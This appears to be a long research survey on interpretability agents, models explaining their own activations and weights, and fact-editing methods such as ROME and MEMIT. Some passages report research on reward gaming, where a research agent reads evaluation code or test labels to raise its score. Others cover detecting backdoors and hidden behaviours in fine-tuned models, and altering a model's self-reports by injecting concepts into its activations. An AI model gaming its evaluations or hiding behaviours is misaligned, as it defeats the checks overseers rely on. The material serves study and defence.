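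Haklay and colleagues tested whether the experiments mattered by mixing their results with scrambled ones. Claude's accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so memory can't fully explain its accuracy. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

### Testing explanations without an answer key

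Haklay and colleagues propose to address this by checking whether components with similar descriptions are interchangeable. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. One set of a head's weights determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what it copies from them. They swapped each set separately and used the average of the two changes in output as the distance between the heads.

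They then scored the groups. A head's score is (t − s) / max(s, t), where s is its average distance to the other heads in its group and t is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If s is 0.1 and t is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

Across five circuits, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ran from −0.13 to 0.07, so it usually did better than chance and worse than the experts. On some runs it beat the experts, with a best score of 0.30 against their 0.16 on a circuit for completing acronyms. This test needs no human answer, but it checks only the grouping, so two perfectly interchangeable heads could share the same wrong description.

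Another option is to use networks whose circuits are known in advance. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers made by compiling short programs into weights and then retraining them to look more like ordinary networks. The programs supply the right answer for each of 163 components, and an agent is unlikely to have memorised these answers.

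Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. They ran it with four language models:

| Model | Correct type of role | Description quality (0–1) | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
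| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes. Claude wrote reliable code, but its tests were weaker, and some checked only part of the hypothesis.

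Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on the network to test its explanation in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A correct description of the task isn't enough for editing weights, because the edit depends on what each component does.

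A trial on a real model gave a different ranking. Llama-3-8B has a known circuit for adding three numbers, and Khan and colleagues asked the agents to explain ten of its components, some of which turned out to be redundant. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions in the main test, got one right and seven wrong. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activations were correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but mistaking correlation for causation would lead an editor to change the wrong weights.

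### Agents that find features

All these agents started with a component that someone had chosen. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that can also choose what to explain. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the agent runs Spanish and other prompts through the model and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active on the Spanish ones. To explain a feature, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then revises its explanation based on the results.

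Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original explanation with up to four revisions on seven measures of quality. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if the original and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would still come first 80% of the time.

Individual examples are better evidence. One feature had been labeled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it mainly responded to informal French. The agent also rediscovered some neurons that researchers had identified by hand in a specially trained transformer. A person or another model still has to sort the prompts into groups, so the search can't yet find features for concepts that nobody has thought to ask about.

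*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested ten agents on this kind of search. Each agent received 20 concepts, one at a time, and had to find the best match for each among 131,072 autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B. The score combined how strongly the feature responded to the concept, how well it distinguished the concept from similar ones, and how well it steered the model. For example, a good feature for Portuguese should respond to Portuguese text but not to English text about Portuguese, and boosting it should make the model write in Portuguese.

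The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by human experts. The agents nearly matched the experts at distinguishing concepts, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. The best agent scored 31.5 at steering, while the experts scored 57.8. Agents often misread their own measurements or confused a concept with the format of the text it appeared in. Some also chose features that made the model's writing worse. The agents were therefore much better at the first level of legibility than at the second and third. More generally capable models tended to do better, so the gap may narrow without new interpretability methods.

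The most ambitious of these systems starts from a research topic. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a database of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 interpretability methods. One agent proposes hypotheses, one runs experiments, one checks the results and one decides what to revise. In one project, the system studied how models keep facts separate from what people believe. For example, if James wrongly thinks that a match is in Los Angeles, a model should be able to give both the location he believes and the actual one.

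In Pythia-1B, the system found one head that mattered for the question about James's belief and three others that mattered for the factual question. Silencing the first head cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, but the model still got 71% of the factual questions right and predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Silencing the other three cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%, so the two mechanisms seem to compete. This result is closer to what an editor needs than a label would be, because it identifies specific parts and some of the side effects of changing them. Wang and colleagues chose it as one of four showcase projects to report, so it is hard to know how often the system succeeds.

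Better tools may help agents less than expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that agents gained no clear advantage from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Agents can often explain a model just by testing its behaviour. Such testing may be enough to predict what the model will do, but it doesn't show which weights to edit.

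### Automating the research itself

These agents all rely on methods that people invented. A forum post, *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, proposes training AI systems to invent new ones. The difficulty is finding a score for this training that a computer can calculate without being given the right explanation.

The post's main suggestion is to score a method by its usefulness on unfamiliar tasks. The method first analyses a model without access to the tasks. A second AI system then uses the analysis to answer questions about the model's behaviour, such as how well the model could perform with the best possible prompt. A compute-intensive search can supply the correct answer for comparison. The method earns a reward if its analysis makes the second system more accurate or reduces the computation that system needs. The post's guess is that about 25 tasks would be enough.

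Another option is to reward short descriptions by adding the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits needed to list everything it gets wrong. Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 1,000 tokens. Listing those tokens takes about 286 bits. If an explanation takes 40 bits to state and makes ten mistakes, listing the mistakes takes about 81 more, or 121 in total. Memorising all 50 tokens would avoid mistakes but still take about 286 bits. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has been trying to develop a general version of this measure, which could compare very different kinds of explanation on the same scale.

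Either score could go up without anyone understanding the network better. The post gives a 5% chance to complete decompilation and 35% to a substantial but incomplete account in terms of features, circuits or something similar. It gives 25% to a collection of specialised predictors that offer no general insight, and 15% to methods that win without looking inside the network. The post suggests that rewarding short descriptions could prevent the last two outcomes. But the shortest description might be very hard to read, and an editor would need one that shows what to change.

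Computers can't check the answers to some of the most important questions, such as whether a model is scheming. Researchers might ask another language model to judge the evidence, but the post warns that a system trained to satisfy this judge would eventually learn the judge's biases instead of the truth about the network.

Even a checkable score can be gamed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that a research agent can raise its score without doing the research by reading the evaluation code or inspecting the test labels. Chen's rule for OpenAI's data shows that an agent predicting neuron activations could have beaten GPT-4 on that data just by noticing the order of the excerpts.

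## Can a language model interpret its own activations and weights?

The agents in these studies examine a network from outside. A model that studies itself might have an advantage, since it already runs on the weights it needs to interpret. Whether it does depends on which of three abilities we mean: reporting on its activations while computing them (introspection), explaining recorded activations given to it as input, or reading its own stored weights. A model could have one of these abilities without the others. For instance, it might correctly report that its activations represent dust without being able to identify the weights that produced them.

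### Reporting activations while running

Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can describe its own thoughts convincingly without examining anything. In 2025 Anthropic ran experiments to distinguish such descriptions from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not be inferred from the model's own earlier output. The model must also recognise the state as its own, rather than just outputting a word whose representation happens to be active. Lindsey had only indirect evidence that models met this last condition.

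His main method, concept injection, puts a known concept into the model's activations and asks whether the model notices:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about dust" and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for other words. The result is a direction that represents dust.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. In the prompt that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used for a follow-up, the researcher says this will happen on half the trials.
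3. Add the dust direction to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers.
4. Have another model grade the answer. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A correct report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it. If half the trials have an injection and the model correctly reports 20% of those, the absence of a correct report lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

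In one odd failure, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could take over the answer completely or turn it into gibberish.

Lindsey tested whether injecting a concept makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. But the model seems to need to know what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

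In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Claude apparently checked its earlier activations to answer, so someone who alters those activations can change what it says about its intentions.

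### Which activations can a model report?

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which parts of Claude's activations are available for such reports. They measured how a small change to the activations h at one layer would alter the activations at the final layer, now and later in the text. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gave a matrix J for each layer. The model already has a matrix W that turns final-layer activations into a score for every token it could produce, so

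scores ≈ W × J × h

gives a list of the words that the activations at an earlier layer generally dispose the model to say. (The full formula also rescales J × h before multiplying by W.) In one test, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The top words included "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although neither appeared in its output.

Each word has its own direction in the activations, and only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. When they split a concept's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, the part inside contained only 6–7% of the variance.

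They then asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. If it had chosen soccer, they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, and Claude said "rugby". Across many categories, swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining parts at the same strength did so in 5%. The method itself accounts for some of this gap because it looks for directions that affect words.

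Other results are less circular. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked Claude's J-space, it could still speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar, but it lost higher-order abilities. In another test, Claude correctly continued a passage in the past tense, though "past" was not among its top J-space words. The word appeared there only when Claude was asked about the time of the events. Claude had used the tense without putting it in a form it could report.

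A model can therefore report some of the contents of its reasoning, but it can't put most of its processing into words. In the arithmetic example, it could perhaps report "nine", but that wouldn't identify the weights that squared the 3. Lindsey also notes that models can give wrong accounts of how they do calculations.

### Explaining recorded activations

A model does not have to introspect to explain activations. In 2024 Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, in which a language model learns to answer questions about activations that it receives as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this for a wider range of questions. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the recorded activations v are added to the oracle's own activations h after rescaling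 them to the same size:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle starts as a copy of the target and trains on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about hidden instructions that the target received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words before or after the recorded activations. For an 8-billion-weight model, training took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

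Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, they fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Its answers to questions about that person were correct about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Untrained copies of the open models were correct about 5% of the time.

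These tests matter because the text the target is reading doesn't contain the answer. When it does, an oracle can reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, a problem called text inversion. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* adds that an oracle, as a capable language model, may reason its way to the right answer without using the activations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong, rarely express uncertainty and don't reveal how the target works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers at once, but says the largest gains will probably come from a better self-supervised training task.

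### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

If a model has privileged access to its own workings, it should learn to explain them better than another model can with the same training. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) by training several models to explain autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each explainer a feature's direction and trained it to produce the feature's existing label. They then tested it on new features and on whole activations, which it had not trained on.

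| Explainer | New features (match with label, 0–100) | Whole activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |

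The target beat a 70-billion-weight model, almost nine times its size, but closely related models did about as well as the target. The 70-billion-weight model also improved greatly when Li and colleagues first trained a layer to translate the target's activations into the larger model's format. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from having activations similar to the target's, as closely related models do. Saying that the target explains itself is also slightly inaccurate, because the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target.

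Two other tasks are closer to what an editor would need. In one, Li and colleagues replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with those from a different prompt, and an explainer model predicted whether Qwen's answer would change, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen predicted the exact result 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for untrained Qwen. In the other, the explainer predicted whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen's answer. The trained copy of Qwen was right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. The copy may have an advantage here simply because it still tends to answer such questions as the original would.

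Other tests show no advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model to judge claims about their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models estimated their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they estimated other models' temperatures. Privileged access seems to help most when the explainer is given internal activations in a format it already uses. There is much less evidence that a model has general knowledge of itself that others can't acquire.

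### Describing changes to the weights

Activations describe only one run, so Atkinson (2024) asked in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* why researchers don't simply train a model to turn weights into explanations.

Interpreting only the changes to a model's weights avoids having to read all of them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each with a different favourite topic that it revealed only after a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any copy, to make the copy name its topic. On 100 copies that the adapter had not seen, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 when the copies were asked without the adapter. But the adapter did not help with a second task, in which models had to summarise news stories they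 had learned.

The adapter learns to describe how the changed weights affect the activations, but it doesn't receive the weights themselves as input. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that such adapters quickly memorise the models they train on and do worse on models fine-tuned in a different way. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. With these examples, the share of behaviours the adapter described rose by 4.7 percentage points on models trained to hide their behaviour.

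*LoRAcles* feeds weight changes directly to a language model. The model learned from up to 100,000 sets of changes and beat earlier methods at finding hidden behaviours. However, it also reports behaviours that aren't there and usually finds only the most prominent change, so it would miss many of the side effects an editor needs to know about.

### Reading a whole network

Reading all of a network's weights is much harder without another version to compare it with. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000. They first taught it to multiply a row of weights by a list of activations. Its accuracy stayed at about 10% for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to 92%.

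Kabra and colleagues next asked the language model to compute the output of a whole MLP in one pass. Its accuracy stopped rising at 45%. A transformer adds the MLP's input to its output, so predictions made from the input alone, without the weights, are also right 45% of the time, and the model had learned this shortcut. When they instead had the model do one multiplication at a time and used ordinary code to combine the results, it simulated new transformers with 99% accuracy. The code could have done the multiplications too, so the achievement is that a language model learned to use weights as input.

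They also trained a version to answer questions about a network's weights, such as whether it has dead neurons, and used the answers to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The training data for this version contained no backdoors. Across four kinds of backdoor, it gave a random backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a random clean one 81% of the time. A formula designed for one kind did slightly better on that kind but worse than chance on a fainter version of it. For the easiest kind, the trained model could catch 94% of backdoored networks while wrongly flagging 20% of clean ones. At those rates, if one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than one in twenty flagged networks would have one.

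Surprisingly, starting from the model that had learned to simulate networks made backdoor detection worse overall. That model had learned to calculate with weights, but detecting backdoors mostly requires recognizing unusual patterns in them. Neither ability provides the explanation needed to edit a network, which is what each part does and why it is there.

Several problems make it difficult to scale this up:

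- Size. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* calculates that if Llama-3.1-8B read one weight per token, it could fit only 0.0016% of its own weights into its input. Packing 4,096 weights into each token raises this to 6.71%, but the model may then struggle to pick out the weights that matter.
- Equivalent weights. Reordering a network's neurons or attention heads, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged. In the network that triples x, very different values for the two weights also gave the same result. A reader has to recognise all these versions as the same network.
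- Missing answers. Training a reader requires networks with known explanations. Small networks built to order, like those Khan and colleagues used, would qualify, but a reader that learns from them may not understand networks that ordinary training produced.

Kabra's reader had special training and outside code. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tests whether a general-purpose model can read a small network without either.

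### Would a network need to be larger than itself?

A common objection is that no network can fully understand itself because that would take a larger network. The strongest version is about storage. Suppose a network has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 16 gigabytes in total, and no shorter description of them exists. A full description would fill the network and leave no room for the ability to reason about it. Adding weights doesn't help, because the description must include those too.

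Prediction raises a similar problem. A system that can see a prediction of its next answer can give a different one, so no such system can correctly predict everything it will do.

The storage argument shows that a network can't contain a complete, incompressible description of itself along with anything else. But the description can be stored outside the network. The model can read a copy of its weights from disk one piece at a time and keep notes in a file, much as compilers translate their own source code. At 4,096 weights per token, Llama-3.1-8B's weights come to about 2 million tokens, enough to fill its context window fifteen times. The prediction argument doesn't rule this out either, because a stored copy doesn't change in response to the model's statements about it.

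The jump from 45% to 99% in Kabra's results is evidence that reading in steps helps, but it is weak evidence that a model could read itself, because the reader was 1.5 million times larger than its target. Li and colleagues' results are more relevant to the question of size, because an 8-billion-weight model explained its own features better than a much larger model did, although it only had to explain one feature at a time.

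A compressed description of the network could also help. An engineer can redesign a database without memorising its records, and an editor might likewise understand how a network looks up facts without knowing each fact. This works only if the network has a description much shorter than its list of weights, and nobody has shown that a large language model does.

Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons also applies to reading in pieces, since a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't come from self-reference, because an outside model, even a larger one, would have it too.

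### What an editor needs to know about itself

To edit itself, a model needs information about which weights produce a behaviour, what changing them would do, and what else depends on them. Introspection provides almost none of this. Even a model that detected every injected thought would report only what was active, not how to change the weights behind it. Li and colleagues trained Qwen to predict the effects of changed activations, which is more useful, but those changes affected only one prompt at a time.

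A model could learn about its activations and weights without introspection, since it or another model could use the same tools as an outside researcher. The practical benefit of self-explanation may be that it needs less training data. When both models were trained to explain Llama's features, Llama reached 71% of its final score with only 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

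That saving might not last through repeated edits, because each one moves the network further from the version its explainer was trained to describe. Activation oracles still worked to some extent on fine-tuned copies of their targets, but the adapters that Boëlle and colleagues tested became less accurate when the fine-tuning method changed. An edit could also alter the model's reports about itself, as injecting "bread" did. A model that edits itself would therefore need to test each new version's behaviour, or use tools outside the edited network, rather than ask the new version whether the edit worked.

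## How can a network's weights be edited to order?

The best-developed methods of weight editing change single facts. After an edit, a model that used to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" might complete it with "Paris". Facts suit this work because a researcher can easily check that the answer has changed and other answers have not. People designed these methods as fixed algorithms, and letting a language model choose the edits is a more recent idea.

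### A layer as a memory

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns a token's activations into neuron activations, k. The second, W, turns these into the MLP's output, Wk. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated W as a memory. The key k identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value Wk contains what the layer retrieves about it.

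"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which layers recall facts. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt and recorded its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name. They then repeated the noisy run with one activation vector restored to its recorded value, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut that probability from an average of 27% to 8.5%. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name raised it by 8.7 percentage points, and the MLPs in the middle layers accounted for much of the effect.

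Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps:

1. Find the key. Put the subject's name after 50 short random passages and average the neuron activations at its last token.
2. Find the value. Use gradient descent to search for an MLP output v that makes the model give the new answer. This step doesn't change any weights.
3. Change W so that k produces v, with as little disturbance as possible to the other pairs in the memory.

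The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the old keys and the columns of V their values. If training found the W with the smallest squared error ‖WK − V‖², then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error while satisfying W′k = v. A Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector Λ, enforces this condition and gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Multiplying by k and setting the result equal to v gives Λ, and therefore

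W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The correction, v − Wk, is the difference between the value we want and the value the layer gives now. C records which directions are most common among the old keys. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹k is the key adjusted to avoid those common directions, and the denominator is a number that scales the correction to exactly the right size for k. The edit is "rank-one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row.

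### Why an edit has side effects

Suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, so the layer returns whatever it receives. We want the key k = (1, 0) to produce v = (0, 2). The correction is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), C⁻¹k is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The edit adds [[−1, 0], [2, 0]] to W:

W′ = [[0, 0], [2, 1]]

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
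| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The key (0, 1) is at a right angle to the edited key (1, 0), so its output stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, and now produces exactly the value meant for (1, 0). In general, the output for another key q moves by the correction times kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k, which is 0.6 for the key (0.6, 0.8).

C can reduce this damage for common keys, but it increases the damage for rare ones. Suppose the old keys were (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The same calculation then moves (0.6, 0.8) by only 0.09 of the correction, but it moves (0, 1), which did not move before, by −0.64 of it. Rare facts are also the ones a test is most likely to leave out. Some overlap between keys is unavoidable if a network stores features in superposition.

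*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses this kind of overlap to predict which facts an edit will disturb. It measures the overlap between two facts by the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations of them.

### From one fact to ten thousand

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits thousands together. It drops the requirement that each new key produce its value exactly, and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs:

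W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, those of R are their corrections, and C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how strongly the edit protects old facts. If C₀ is the identity matrix, the edit in the example makes only half the intended change, and (1, 0) produces (0.5, 1). MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. It uses six layers in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

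Both methods were tested on CounterFact, a set of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table gives percentages for GPT-J. An edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. For similar subjects, the model should still favor the true answers.

| Edits to GPT-J | New answer preferred | Preferred after rephrasing | Similar subjects unharmed |
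|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, one edit per fresh copy | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits in a row | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |

The single-edit row comes from an earlier, smaller sample. After 10,000 consecutive ROME edits, the model chose between the two answers at about chance level.

Many later methods keep this framework but change how it balances new facts against old ones. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts an edit to directions that the old keys don't use. In the two-neuron example, the old keys use every direction, so AlphaEdit couldn't make the edit. A real layer has thousands of neurons, which leaves more directions unused.

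### What does an edited model know?

Success rates close to 100% depend on lenient tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then let them answer freely. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. Those tests feed the model the correct answer word by word as it answers and cut off its output at the right length, which hides later mistakes. The average somewhat understates how well weight editing works, because two of the six methods add new components instead and did very badly. On the same model, ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

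A stranger failure is that an edited model can give its new answer even after the word "not". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English instead of French. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods tested failed this way on all four datasets. The researchers suspect that the edits create a shortcut from the name to the new answer, much like the tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier.

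This is unsurprising given how ROME finds its key. A language model processes "Darrieux" before "is" or "is not", so the edited layer adds the same value at that token in both cases. Only later processing could distinguish the two sentences, and the edit does nothing to help with that.

Changing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy and stop treating it as a Paris landmark. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, a term that also covers unwanted changes to unrelated facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first systematic test of ripple effects and describes logical consequences as the hardest category. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, on 100 edits about well-known subjects, its own method got 26% of the logical consequences right, AlphaEdit 21%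 and MEMIT 19%. The sample is too small to rank the methods, but all three did badly. Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" are separate associations in the model, so each needs its own edit.

Newer methods do better partly because they are given the consequences of each edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative gain over the best earlier method on questions that take two to four steps of reasoning. Its method receives each edit together with the other facts that have to change along the chain of reasoning.

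So far, ordinary training seems to integrate a fact more thoroughly than direct weight edits do. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for signs of belief, including how far models use an implanted fact in related contexts. Direct edits failed to implant facts deeply, while fine-tuning on documents that a language model had written to fit the new fact often succeeded, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports similar success with stories and no loss on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

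### Collapse after many edits

Self-improvement would require many edits, each starting from the results of the last. In the two-neuron example, the first edit damaged the output for (0.6, 0.8). A second edit of the same kind repairs that output but damages two others. The output for (1, 0) changes from (0, 2) to (0.36, 1.28), and the output for (0, 1), which the first edit left alone, becomes (0.48, 0.04).

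Real models show the same pattern on a larger scale. According to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a model gradually loses neighbouring facts as edits accumulate, then fails abruptly. Yang and colleagues found that success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits. Researchers have several explanations for the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes it to damage to the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, on which general abilities depend. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to the weakest directions in the activations, where even a small edit is large compared with the normal signal. These two explanations could both be right.

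Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the problem to how successive edits build on each other. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 edits made one at a time, although 10,000 edits computed together did little harm. If each edit is made without regard to earlier ones, the weights drift, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of edits. With methods that protect earlier keys, this worst-case drift grows only with the logarithm of that number.

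The remedy stores the original weights and a running total of the keys. After each edit, it uses them to set W to exactly what a joint calculation of all the edits so far would have given. In the small example, a joint calculation can satisfy both edits with [[0, 0.75], [2, −0.5]], although the output for (0, 1) then changes to (0.75, −0.5). The drift stays within a fixed limit, however many edits follow. This guarantee covers one layer, or several layers with independent goals, but many current methods edit layers that affect one another.

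| Qwen3-8B on CounterFact | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer is the top answer | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| The same, after rephrasing | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Unrelated answers preserved | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The very poor results in the third row come from an unreliable measure. Figures in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) imply that an unedited Llama-3-8B scores only about 18% on a similar test. The MMLU scores are better evidence that the model still works after editing. The second row is more worrying, since the model fails to give half of the new facts when the question is worded differently.

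In other tests, performance drops after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether models edited with a new method use the edited facts when following instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

Edits can also make the tools used to interpret a network less accurate. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used a transcoder to study edited copies of Gemma-2-2B, and the transcoder's accuracy fell sharply as edits accumulated. The experiments therefore used only one edit per copy.

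### Locating a fact and editing it

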